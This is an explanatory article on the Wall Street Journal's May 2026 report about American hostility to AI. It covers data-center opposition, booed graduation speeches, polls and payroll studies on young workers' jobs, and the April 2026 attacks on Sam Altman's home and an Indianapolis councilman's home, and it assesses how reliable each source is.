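# The Wall Street Journal's May 2026 report on the American backlash against AI

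## What the Wall Street Journal reported on 19 May 2026

On 19 May 2026 the Wall Street Journal published a long news report by Amrith Ramkumar, Katherine Blunt and Lindsay Ellis on many Americans' hostility to artificial intelligence (AI). It opens with the claim that the AI industry is growing fast and Americans' dislike of AI may be growing faster. The report covers boos at graduation speeches, two violent attacks, a local election, a series of polls unfavorable to AI and many stalled building projects. Political Wire's *The American Rebellion Against AI Is Gaining Steam* (2026), published the same morning, excerpts the report under the Journal's own headline. The Greek newspaper To Vima carries the full text under license.

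### Data centers and local consent

Much of the anger the reporters described is directed at data centers. These are buildings full of computers that train and run AI models and host other online services, and they use large amounts of electricity and often water. Training a model means processing enormous amounts of text and other data on thousands of chips, often for months. Once the model is on sale, answering users' questions takes additional computing power. Bigger training runs have tended to produce better models, and better models attract more users, so demand for computing power has kept rising.

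The largest US technology companies set aside a record $725 billion for capital spending in 2026, most of it for data centers, according to Bove (2026) in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are fighting a losing*. The biggest planned sites would each draw more than a gigawatt of power, which opponents of the industry say is about as much as the city of Seattle uses (OK Energy Today, *Growing technology battles*, 2026). Very large sites like these are usually built for one of the biggest technology companies, and the industry calls them hyperscale data centers.

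In *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, Seets and Radde (2026) of the Pew Research Center counted more than 3,000 data centers in operation and more than 1,500 in development. About 38% of Americans live within five miles of an operating one. While 87% of operating data centers are in urban areas, 67% of planned ones are in rural areas, and 39% of planned ones are in counties that have none today.

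Few people seem to know how close they live to a data center. Bove reported that only 8% of 6,872 registered voters surveyed by the advisory firm Milltown Partners were sure that they lived near one. Seets and Radde found that people near a data center and people far from one hold similar views of its effects on the environment, energy costs and jobs. Miquel Vila, an analyst who tracks local opposition, told Bove that some opponents with no data center nearby see the buildings as "the embodiment of AI" and hope to stop the technology by stopping construction.

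Unlike releasing a chatbot, building a data center often requires a local government to rezone the land, which means changing what its owner may build there. The state utility commission, which approves electricity prices, may also have to approve the project's power contract. Voters elect many of these officials and can remove them. In Indiana alone, a consumer campaigner counted more than a dozen projects that had lost rezoning petitions, according to an Associated Press story that Fortune (2026) ran in January. The same story cites a securities filing in which Microsoft listed community opposition and local moratoriums (temporary bans on approving or building a type of project) among its business risks.

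Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley described public pushback as an emerging "binding constraint", in a note cited in Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026). In the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), researchers at the University of Virginia class public opinion with land, water and electricity as a resource that the industry cannot do without, and one that can change within months. Projects can still proceed despite local opposition, as in Saline, Michigan, where construction of a $16 billion data center went ahead over local objections, Fortune (2026) reported on 18 May.

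### The report's claims, in order

The report opened with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. On the Friday before publication, he told University of Arizona graduates that the changes AI brings would be larger and faster than earlier ones, and the crowd booed. Other graduation speakers who mentioned AI had also been booed.

Ramkumar, Blunt and Ellis then wrote that poll respondents had "overwhelmingly voiced concerns". They reported that consumers resent rises in energy prices that the spread of data centers has made worse, that workers expect widespread job losses, and that parents worry AI will undermine education and harm children's mental health. The reporters described these concerns in their own words and gave no figures for them. They added that the anger had led to protests, changed election results and set off isolated acts of violence.

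The Journal described two attacks. According to a federal complaint, a 20-year-old Texan threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, in April and made threats at the company's headquarters. A few days earlier, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had recently approved a data center. Gibson told the reporters he found a note under the doormat that read "NO DATA CENTERS".

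The Wall Street Journal reported that pollsters and historians consider the souring of opinion on AI "all but unprecedented in its speed". It quoted one of them, Gregory Ferenstein, who could not recall anything intensifying so quickly. He had recently run a poll with researchers at Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. In it, 77% of technology founders wanted the country to speed up AI innovation as much as it could, but only about half of Republicans and 30% of Democrats agreed.

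The article's section on politics cites unnamed political analysts who called the rise in AI's salience unprecedented too. Salience means how important voters think an issue is, whichever side they take. The main example was Festus, Missouri, where voters removed four city council members a week after the council approved a $6 billion data center. The Journal reported that dozens of communities from Maine to Arizona were trying to ban new data centers, and that some 360,000 Americans had joined Facebook groups against them. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, said people felt "under siege". Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, had found that AI gained importance faster over the past year than any other of 39 issues, though it still trailed the economy, immigration and foreign policy.

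The reporters described all this as an acute crisis for the industry. Investors had bet tens of billions of dollars that OpenAI, its rival Anthropic and others could keep obtaining more computing power, and AI companies were spending hundreds of millions on the midterm elections to fight the backlash. Data Center Watch, a tracking project, counted at least 48 projects worth about $156 billion that local opposition blocked or delayed in 2025. Heatmap, a climate news outlet and data provider, counted a record 20 cancellations in the first quarter of 2026. The day before publication, Texas agriculture commissioner Sid Miller called for a moratorium on new hyperscale data centers in the state.

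The last part of the article concerns persuasion. Executives had deepened the public's mistrust by blaming AI for steep job cuts. Dylan Patel, who runs the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, predicted large protests against OpenAI and Anthropic within months. Thousands of people had written to utility regulators about the cost of data centers, according to documents collected by the AI startup Halcyon. One writer was Ndubisi Okoye, a Detroit muralist who objected on environmental grounds and also feared for future work as an artist. In Memphis, Justin Pearson, a Democrat, was running for Congress on his opposition to a data center run by Elon Musk's company xAI. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, had sued xAI over gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi.

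At President Trump's urging, big technology companies had promised to pay more for their electricity. Trump said data centers "need some PR help". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed "doomers", lingering anger at social media companies and negative press coverage. At an industry conference in Washington, one executive complained of "cave people" who oppose all development. Ernest Popescu, whose company is developing the data center that Gibson approved, told the same audience that the industry's message no longer matched what was happening outside.

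### Who supplied the evidence

The individual events are the easiest part of the report to check. The boos, the Festus vote and the NAACP's lawsuit all took place in public or left a record. The reporters took their account of the attack on Altman's home from a complaint that prosecutors still had to prove, and they relied on Gibson's own account of the notes in Indianapolis.

The counts come from organizations with differing interests in the subject. Campaigners against the AI build-out produced the Facebook figure. The Journal's reporters described Data Center Watch only as an organization tracking the trend. Vila, who maintains it, works for 10a Labs, according to Fortune. According to Built In's *10a Labs*, that company sells AI security research and intelligence to "AI unicorns", very large corporations and technology leaders, so its customers include the businesses that opponents are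 fighting. Heatmap's cancellation figures come from Heatmap Pro, which Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* calls an "intelligence platform". Data Center Watch also counts delayed projects, while Heatmap's figure of 20 covers only those that developers abandoned.

Blue Rose Research has the clearest political purpose of the pollsters. The slides behind its finding, *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), rank AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, a ranking the Journal's reporters left out. Toward the end, the firm compares campaign-style videos by how much each raises support for Democrats. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, pointed to this comparison in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) and called the whole document Democratic Party messaging.

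The rest is the judgment of people the reporters quoted or paraphrased, most of whom have a stake in the debate. Hawley has proposed bills to regulate data centers and AI companies, Pearson was seeking votes, Lehane speaks for OpenAI, and Patel's firm advises on AI infrastructure. The report's boldest claim, that opinion has turned at an almost unprecedented speed, is also a judgment. The reporters credited it to pollsters and historians, but they quoted only one pollster and named no historian. The figures they took from Ferenstein's poll compare groups of people at a single time, so they don't show how fast opinion changed.

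### The 360,000 Facebook members

The Coalition for Responsible Data Center Development, Evitable and Together Against AI compiled the Facebook count. Matthew Shaw, one of the researchers, said in the release that OK Energy Today published that they originally wanted to list the groups so people could find one near them. When they updated the membership numbers in February, the growth surprised them, and they began recording it every month.

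They searched Facebook for local groups opposed to data centers and added up the membership totals that the site displays. By April 2026 they had found 268 groups in 37 states, 209 of which had formed within the previous six months, more than one a day. The groups in swing states had more than 100,000 members.

The fourfold growth is a cautious estimate. OK Energy Today's *Growing data center opposition* (2026) reports that observed membership rose from roughly 76,000 in December 2025 to 368,000 in April, nearly a fivefold increase. Some of that increase came from better searching, because the researchers had missed groups in the early months and added them later. They therefore reported that membership had roughly quadrupled, to about 360,000, which implies a December total closer to 90,000.

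They also believe that they are still missing many groups. They did not find at least 30% of the groups that existed during their March data collection until April, and they infer from such misses that they have found at most 70% of all groups. Small new groups are the hardest to find. The count leaves out people who organize offline or on other platforms.

Other features of the method push the total up. People who belong to two groups are counted twice. Joining takes a click, and the researchers cannot tell from a total whether a member is an active opponent, a curious neighbor, a journalist or an employee of the developer. Some groups are also very large. Pennsylvania Data Center Resistance had 41,300 members in a screenshot that accompanies Good Good Good's *Data center proposals keep coming to Pennsylvania*. The total is good evidence that online organizing grew very quickly over one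 winter, but it is only a rough count of individual opponents. The Journal's phrase "some 360,000 Americans" is more definite than the method allows.

### Earlier reports of the backlash

Much of this had been reported before 19 May. The New York Times had published an article on the same movement by 30 April, when IFP (2026), a news digest at New York University, linked to it. The Miami Herald carried a syndicated copy titled *From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum*. The article profiled an evangelical pastor in Texas, a rock musician in Idaho and two Republican farmers in Indiana, none of whom had been politically active before.

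Axios published its own account on 17 May, citing booing at a different graduation speech, several polls and Heatmap's cancellation count. On 18 May, Fortune published the Data Center Watch total that the Journal later used, 48 projects worth $156 billion. Fortune also reported 188 local opposition groups in 40 states, a smaller count of the opposition than the Facebook researchers' count.

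## Graduation speakers booed, and the fear of job losses

Between 8 and 15 May 2026, graduates at three public universities booed speakers who talked about AI. The Journal's report opens with the third incident, in Arizona. Many of the graduates who later explained why they booed said they were about to look for work and expected AI to leave fewer jobs for them. Surveys suggest that most young people share this worry, and payroll data gives it some support. Economists don't yet know how much of the fall in entry-level jobs AI has caused.

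### Three speeches in eight days

Gloria Caulfield, an executive at the Orlando property developer Tavistock, spoke on 8 May to arts, humanities and communication graduates at the University of Central Florida (UCF). The first part of the speech went smoothly, according to the student news outlet Knight News. She urged the graduates to soak in the experience, described the career of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos at length and praised the arts as good for people's health. She then called change daunting and said, "The rise of artificial intelligence is the next industrial revolution."

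404 Media's *Students Boo Commencement Speaker After She Calls AI the ‘Next Industrial Revolution’* reports that murmurs spread through the crowd and became boos when Caulfield paused. Someone yelled "AI sucks!" Caulfield turned around, hands out, and asked what had happened. "Okay, I struck a chord," she told the graduates. "May I finish?" The crowd cheered when she said that AI had not been a factor in people's lives only a few years ago, then booed again when she added that it was now in the palm of everyone's hand. "Oh, I love it," Orlando Weekly quotes her as replying. "Passion. Let's go." She then compared AI with the internet and, before she finished, again called AI an industrial revolution.

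Scott Borchetta, chief executive of Big Machine Records, spoke the following afternoon at Middle Tennessee State University, which had recently named its media college after him. He called AI a tool and compared an unused tool to a fine instrument still in its case, the student newspaper MTSU Sidelines reported. He told the graduates that the music industry had changed more in the past 10 years than in the 50 before. The booing followed his next remark: "AI is rewriting production as we sit here."

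Borchetta was less conciliatory than Caulfield. "Deal with it," he answered, according to Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026), an NPR story. As the booing went on, he told the graduates to do something about it and make the tool work for them. The student paper also quotes him as saying "Hear me now or pay me later." He also reassured them that AI would not change the value of great content and storytelling. The university later said it understood students' concerns about their careers, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *CEO defends AI after graduates boo commencement speech*.

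Eric Schmidt spoke in the University of Arizona's stadium in Tucson on the evening of Friday 15 May, according to the university's *Thousands celebrate the newest graduating class at U of A's 162nd Commencement* (2026). Some outlets give the wrong date, including SiliconANGLE, whose *Eric Schmidt booed during commencement speech over AI remarks* (2026) puts the speech on Sunday.

Schmidt began his speech with 1982, when Time magazine chose the computer in place of a person of the year. He said that he and his colleagues had believed they were building something for the greater good, but that the results had turned out to be more complicated. The booing began to build as he said that AI would touch "every profession, every classroom, every hospital, every laboratory", according to the Associated Press story *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026* (Hollingsworth and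 Gecker, 2026). Fox Business' *Eric Schmidt met with boos during University of Arizona commencement speech* reports that the booing grew louder when he compared AI with earlier technological revolutions.

Schmidt answered the crowd, "I can hear you," and described a fear among the graduates "that the machines are coming, that the jobs are evaporating". He called such fears rational. He argued that the future was not yet settled and that the graduates could help to shape AI, and they booed that as well. The university's account quotes this part of the speech at some length but omits the boos.

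### How far the booing was about AI

At UCF it is hard to find another explanation. The audience booed Caulfield's praise of AI and, seconds later, cheered when she mentioned a time without it. The graduates who spoke to Knight News called her remarks tone-deaf. One of them, Don Strouble, was going into journalism and thought AI had compromised that career. He also objected to AI's effects on the environment and on people living near data centers. Another, Jason Gansham, pointed out that the audience was heading for the entry-level positions that AI tends to eliminate. Both had studied subjects in which AI now produces passable work cheaply, so their reaction may not be typical of graduates in fields such as nursing or engineering.

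The Arizona case is more mixed because some students had objected to Schmidt before he spoke. His former partner Michelle Ritter filed a lawsuit in 2025 that includes allegations of sexual assault, and student activist groups criticized the university for inviting him. Schmidt denies the allegations, which an attorney has described as fabricated, and in early 2026 a judge sent the dispute to arbitration, Fox Business reported. More than 1,200 people signed a petition, and flyers urged the audience to boo or turn their backs, according to VCPost's *University of Arizona Students Boo Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2026). The university defended its choice by citing his role in Google's rise and his support for scientific research.

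Olivia Malone, a 22-year-old graduate, told Hollingsworth and Gecker that people sitting near her shouted "Epstein files!" Schmidt's name appears in released documents about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which does not in itself imply wrongdoing. Malone's own complaint was about AI. She said students are "discouraged from using it and penalized for using it", and then the university brought in a champion of AI to address them. The speech felt to her like a long advertisement for Gemini, Google's AI model. Schmidt has a financial interest in AI. SiliconANGLE notes that his family office has reportedly invested in more than a dozen AI startups and that Anthropic is in its portfolio.

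Some of the crowd probably came ready to boo Schmidt whatever he talked about, but reporters who described the speech agree that the mood turned when he got to AI. The reaction is reasonable evidence of hostility to AI, though the volume of the booing is a poor measure of that hostility.

Students elsewhere also objected to AI but got less press attention. Students at Marquette University in Milwaukee petitioned against having Chris Duffey, who promotes AI at the software company Adobe, as their speaker. He spoke anyway, and one graduate told Hollingsworth and Gecker that she and others around her booed. At Glendale Community College near Phoenix, an AI system read the wrong names as students crossed the stage. The audience booed the college's president when she explained why, NPR reported.

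Students can also protest a technology executive for reasons that have little to do with AI. In June, students walked out on Google's chief executive at Stanford's commencement over a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Google CEO booed at Stanford commencement over Israel contract*.

At least one speaker got applause for a line about AI. In early May, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak told graduates of Grand Valley State University in Michigan that they all had AI, then explained that he meant "actual intelligence". He then poked fun at attempts to build an artificial brain, according to PC Gamer's *Apple legend Steve Wozniak makes history again*. The crowd was applauding a joke at AI's expense, so the applause is consistent with the boos elsewhere.

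Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, would be a better counterexample. He gave the keynote at Carnegie Mellon, a university known for computer science, on 10 May, and the university called it inspiring. But official accounts are weak evidence of how an audience received a speech, as Arizona's account shows.

The three speeches can't show how often students object, and surveys are a better guide to that. American colleges hold many graduation ceremonies each spring, and reporters had little reason to write about a speaker who mentioned AI to polite silence.

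### What young people and workers told pollsters

Several polls from 2025 and 2026 asked about AI and jobs. The answers depend heavily on whose job the question was about.

| Poll | Who answered | View | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Institute of Politics, 2025 | College students | AI is a threat to their job prospects | About 70% | Hollingsworth and Gecker |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | Generation Z | AI will decrease job opportunities | 81% | Michigan Public |
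| Fox News, March 2026 | Registered voters | AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates over five years | About 60% | O'Brien and Sanders |
| Fox News, March 2026 | Employed voters | Not very or not at all concerned that AI could eliminate their current job | About 70% | O'Brien and Sanders |
| Gallup, February 2026 | Employed adults | New technology is very or somewhat likely to eliminate their current job within five years | 18% | O'Brien and Sanders |

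Most voters expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, but most employed voters were not worried about their own jobs. Students can't separate the two so easily, because they are worried about jobs they don't have yet.

The Gallup survey is the largest of these, with 23,717 respondents and a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026, *‘I don’t need help’*). The share expecting to lose their job rose from 15% to 18% in a year, an increase that is small but probably real. Gallup asked about "new technology, automation, robots or AI" together, so the share worried about AI alone may be lower. Among people whose employers have adopted AI, 23% expected to lose their job.

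Gallup also asked workers why they avoid AI. About half of employees used it at work once a year or less. Among those who had AI tools available but didn't use them, 46% said they preferred to keep working the way they do now. Roughly four in ten said they were ethically opposed to AI, and similar shares were concerned about data privacy or doubted that AI could help with their work. About a quarter had tried it at work and not found it useful. Fear of losing a job was a less common reason. Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland, uses AI every week for mundane tasks but makes her own slides, because it took her time to get good at making them.

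Young people use AI heavily despite their dislike of it. Fortune (2026) reported on 19 May that in a survey by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, an education charity, 57% of college students said they used AI in their coursework weekly and 20% said daily. A separate Gallup poll of people aged 14 to 29 found that anger about AI had grown over the past year while excitement and hope had declined. Only 18% of young people now feel hopeful about it, according to Semafor.

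Kareen Gill, a recent political science graduate of American University, described that change to NPR. She said her generation was excited at first by a tool that could write an essay, but doesn't want it interfering with jobs that students have spent four years preparing for. She had already noticed fewer internships and entry-level openings.

### Whether AI is reducing entry-level jobs

Unemployment among college graduates aged 22 to 27 has reached its highest level in a dozen years, Hollingsworth and Gecker reported. But that figure includes unemployment from all causes, so finding out whether AI is responsible requires comparing jobs that AI can do with jobs it can't.

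The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen made that comparison in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), using records from the payroll company ADP. They followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in total, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", meaning how susceptible the tasks are to automation by a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Software development and customer service are highly exposed, unlike construction. They tracked employment in each group from November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

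Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The economists therefore estimate that young workers' employment in the exposed groups is 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the others. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in the exposed occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, so these figures show no sign of mass job losses.

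The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Young workers in the most exposed jobs have left or lost them less often since 2022. This matches the split in the polls quite well, since people already in work are mostly calm about their own jobs, and the jobs that are disappearing are ones new graduates would have applied for.

The economists describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the employment gap. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), gives reasons to suspect that it did. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. It remains when they leave out technology firms and computing jobs, so the end of the tech industry's hiring boom cannot be the whole explanation. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where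 people use AI to do tasks outright, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it as an aid. The economists determined how people use AI in each occupation from records of their use of Anthropic's model Claude.

There are also three good reasons for doubt. One is that exposed jobs tend to employ graduates, so anything else that hurt young graduates would look like an effect of AI. When the economists adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. The payroll data don't show which estimate is better. The smaller one is better if, for instance, disrupted schooling during the pandemic made recent graduates less attractive to employers. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

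The pandemic is another possible explanation. Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI boomed in 2020 relative to other jobs, then began falling back well before ChatGPT was released. Of the roughly 30-point relative decline since that peak, about 13 points only reversed the boom. The other 17 took employment in exposed jobs below its 2018 and 2019 level, which the boom can't easily explain.

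National data cast the most serious doubt on applying the 19% figure to graduates in general. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their comparison with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, it showed a gap of about 2 percentage points between the most and least exposed young workers, with a margin of error that included zero. The payroll records showed a gap of 13 points over a comparable period. The firms in the payroll sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations, so their records may overstate the gap in the country as a whole.

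Remote work is a rival explanation. In a 2026 study of online professional profiles and job postings, Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and employment weakened considerably once they accounted for working from home. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of young people among new hires. The two explanations are hard to separate because AI can often do the jobs that people can do entirely by computer at home.

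Evidence from France on hiring is similar. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, published by the Banque de France on 8 October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. Fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that reported using AI intensively was similar to that at other firms.

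This is compatible with the Stanford result. If a firm hires fewer people and fewer people leave, its headcount can stay level while newcomers find it harder to get a job there. Young workers are also a small part of the workforce (under 10% of the Stanford sample), so a sharp fall in their employment has little effect on the total.

The French economists' comparison of firms comes closer to testing AI use, whereas exposure is only an estimate of what AI could do in a job. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and if growing firms adopt it sooner, their growth could hide jobs that AI has replaced. The hiring figure also covers only permanent contracts, so a shift toward temporary ones would lower it even if young people found as much work as before.

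According to Gizmodo, an Irish government report also concluded that AI had affected employment mainly through hiring and entry rather than by displacing existing workers. Similar findings from three countries make it less likely that the American pattern is a quirk of one company's payroll records. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because interest rates rose and remote work spread in all three countries around the same time.

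### Layoffs that executives blame on AI

Some executives have blamed AI for the job cuts that the Journal mentioned, and some have been open about hiring less. The chief executives of Shopify and Duolingo have told staff to consider AI before hiring another person, Gizmodo reported. The global chairman of the accounting firm PwC said it had dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people by 2026 because "now we have artificial intelligence". Fox Business reported that IBM and the payments company Klarna have publicly discussed using AI to reduce staffing in some roles.

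Critics reply that companies often use AI as an excuse for layoffs. A company that cuts staff because sales are weak, or because it hired too many people a few years ago, has an incentive to present the cuts as a sign of technological progress. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, partly agrees. It finds that the first layoffs attributable to AI have come mainly in finance and IT, the industries most exposed to it, but adds that companies sometimes cite AI to hide other reasons for cutting jobs.

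This makes layoffs attributed to AI difficult to count. A tally of employers' announcements relies on the reasons employers chose to give, so it will include cuts that would have happened anyway and miss companies that replaced people with AI without saying so. It also leaves out graduates who would have been hired if not for AI. On the evidence so far, people lose jobs to AI more often in this way than through layoffs.

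The payroll data partly supports the critics. If AI were already putting many people out of work, departures from the most exposed jobs should have risen, but among young workers they fell. There may be exceptions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hyman and others that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed college graduates in California.

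## The April 2026 attacks on Sam Altman's home and an Indianapolis councilman's home

The two attacks took place four days apart in April 2026, and neither injured anyone. The Journal attributed both to a "wave of anger" about AI. That explanation is plausible for the shooting at Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis, although police had not identified a suspect as of the next day. It is less convincing for the attack on Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, because the defendant seems to have feared that AI would wipe out humanity, a much older worry than the recent anger over data centers and jobs. He has pleaded not guilty to the state charges.

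### The shooting in Indianapolis

Gibson, a Democrat on the City-County Council, woke to gunfire shortly before 1 a.m. on Monday 6 April. He said in a statement to Mirror Indy that someone had fired 13 rounds at his home while his eight-year-old son was there. The bullets struck a few steps from the table where the boy had been playing the day before. Gibson found a note that read "No Data Centers". Two days later he found another, which read "f— you", according to the Journal's text in To Vima.

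Most of these details come from Gibson, but police confirmed the main one. Officers who went to the house at about 9 a.m. found bullet holes in the door, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026). The Indiana Lawyer's *Indy police, FBI investigating shots fired at City-County Council member's home* reports that the FBI joined the investigation.

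The Journal wrote that Gibson had "recently approved" a data center, which is not quite right. The city's Metropolitan Development Commission approved the project, known as Metrobloks, a few days before the shooting, according to the local television station WRTV. Gibson was not one of the officials who approved it, but he was its most visible local supporter. He had spoken in favor of rezoning the land, which is in his district, and said the project would create about 300 jobs over three years, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

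Police had made no arrests by 7 April, and there seems to be no later report of one, so the notes are the only direct evidence of motive. Whoever left them clearly wanted Gibson to connect the shooting with the data center. But the notes don't show whether that person lived nearby, had taken part in the campaign against the project or cared about AI at all, since people also oppose data centers because of noise, water use or electricity prices.

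### The attack in San Francisco

At about 3:30 a.m. on 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home and started a small fire on top of the driveway gate. Less than an hour later, a man tried to break the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and threatened to burn the building down. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, at the headquarters. Prosecutors allege that he carried out both attacks. Fortune (2026) reported on 13 April that the federal complaint names neither Altman nor OpenAI, but that both have confirmed they were the targets. By early May, officials had not said whether Altman was at home at the time.

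Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama traveled to San Francisco to kill Altman. Their main evidence is a document titled "Your Last Warning", which police say they found on him. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) says the document called for killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors, and listed names and addresses. Prosecutors also say he admitted in it to trying to kill Altman and asked others to join him, and that he emailed a version to his former college the same day.

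Moreno-Gama faces separate federal and state prosecutions. The federal charges, filed on 13 April, are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. The eight state charges include attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The state charges carry penalties of 19 years to life, Newsday (2026) reported. He pleaded not guilty to them on 5 May.

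The large gap between the state and federal penalties reflects a dispute about intent. Diamond Ward, the defendant's public defender in the state case, accused prosecutors of "turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. The damage was minor, but that doesn't show what the person who threw the device meant to do. Prosecutors rely on the document and on evidence of planning. At a bail hearing on 12 May, they said the defendant had spent weeks preparing and had traveled with a gun and a list of targets.

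Ward, one of the suspect's lawyers, asked the judge to release him or set bail at $10,000, saying he had no criminal history and strong support from his family and church. Another of his lawyers asked whether the court would treat the case the same way if the alleged victim were not a billionaire. Judge Kenneth Wine kept him in jail, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. Wine accepted that the suspect might be "seriously mentally ill" but said the court had to protect the public.

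In June, police were investigating whether Moreno-Gama had help. They wanted to identify a young woman who had called his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout for him, according to records obtained by the San Francisco Chronicle and cited in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and she may not have known of any plan.

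On 8 July, a judge scheduled the state case's preliminary hearing for 19 August, to decide whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. It is unclear whether the hearing went ahead on that date.

### Extinction fears and mental illness

Moreno-Gama's alleged writings express a fear of AI itself. The document that police found discussed the technology's purported risk to humanity and "our impending extinction", according to the complaint. He had used the alias "Butlerian Jihadist" in online discussions of AI risk, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*. The name refers to a war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. In the months before the attack, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". He had also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with a podcast's hosts, according to a CNN story carried by KRDO. The phrase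 refers to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

His lawyers instead attribute the attack to a mental health crisis. Ward said he had publicly advocated peaceful ways of dealing with the danger of AI. She told the court that he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that by July she was describing his condition at the time of the attack as acute psychosis.

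San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said in the spring that there was no evidence of mental health issues in the man accused of attacking Altman's home. She saw "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be", according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. But at the July hearing, the court heard that he has a diagnosis that qualifies him for diversion, in which a court suspends a prosecution while the defendant receives treatment. The defense said it was not pursuing diversion for the time being.

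But a diagnosis does not rule out a political motive. Someone in a psychotic crisis can still plan, and the beliefs they act on often come from what they have been reading. On the evidence so far, Moreno-Gama most likely sincerely feared extinction from AI and was also seriously ill. Psychiatrists, and perhaps a jury, will have to judge how much each contributed.

Federal prosecutors have been more cautious about motive than some headline writers. Craig Missakian, the US attorney in San Francisco, said his office would treat the attack on Altman's home as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials. He said the investigation was only beginning.

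### Whether warnings about AI incite violence

The attack brought new scrutiny to people who warn that AI could cause human extinction. OpenAI's Lehane later blamed these "doomers" in part for the public's poor opinion of AI. Some online commentators described Moreno-Gama as an activist for PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems.

PauseAI rejected this description and condemned the attack. He had joined its public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there, the group said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). Stop AI, a separate group that took direct action against OpenAI in 2025, also condemned the violence. Fortune (2026) reported on 15 April that both groups said he had never been a member. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter controls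 on advanced AI, also condemned the attack.

The warnings plausibly played some part. Someone who believes that a few executives are about to cause everyone's death may conclude that killing those executives is justified. Prosecutors describe the document as starting from the premise of extinction and going on to call for murder. One person interviewed for the CNN story said it is "not unusual" for such movements to "produce a radical flank", a minority that uses tactics the majority rejects.

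But influencing someone is different from inciting them to violence, and these groups urge people not to be violent. Many people have heard the same warnings, and very few have attacked anyone. We can't tell from one defendant, who was probably ill, how much the warnings raise the risk of violence, or whether he would have fixed on another cause without them.

Blaming "doomers" is also awkward for AI companies, because their own leaders have given similar warnings. In 2023 Altman signed a Center for AI Safety statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. After the attack, he said that fear of AI was justified, according to eWeek. In its official response, OpenAI called robust debate part of a healthy democracy and said there was no place for violence against anyone on any side, and it did not blame its critics.

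Even if the warnings raise the risk somewhat, that doesn't mean people should stop giving them. Whether AI could cause extinction is a factual question, and a violent reaction to the claim doesn't change the answer. Critics of AI can clearly reject violence and report people who seem dangerous. In November 2025, for example, Stop AI feared that someone associated with the group might be a danger to himself or others, so it issued a public warning and took steps to alert security staff at the largest AI companies. Around the same time, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of an alleged threat.

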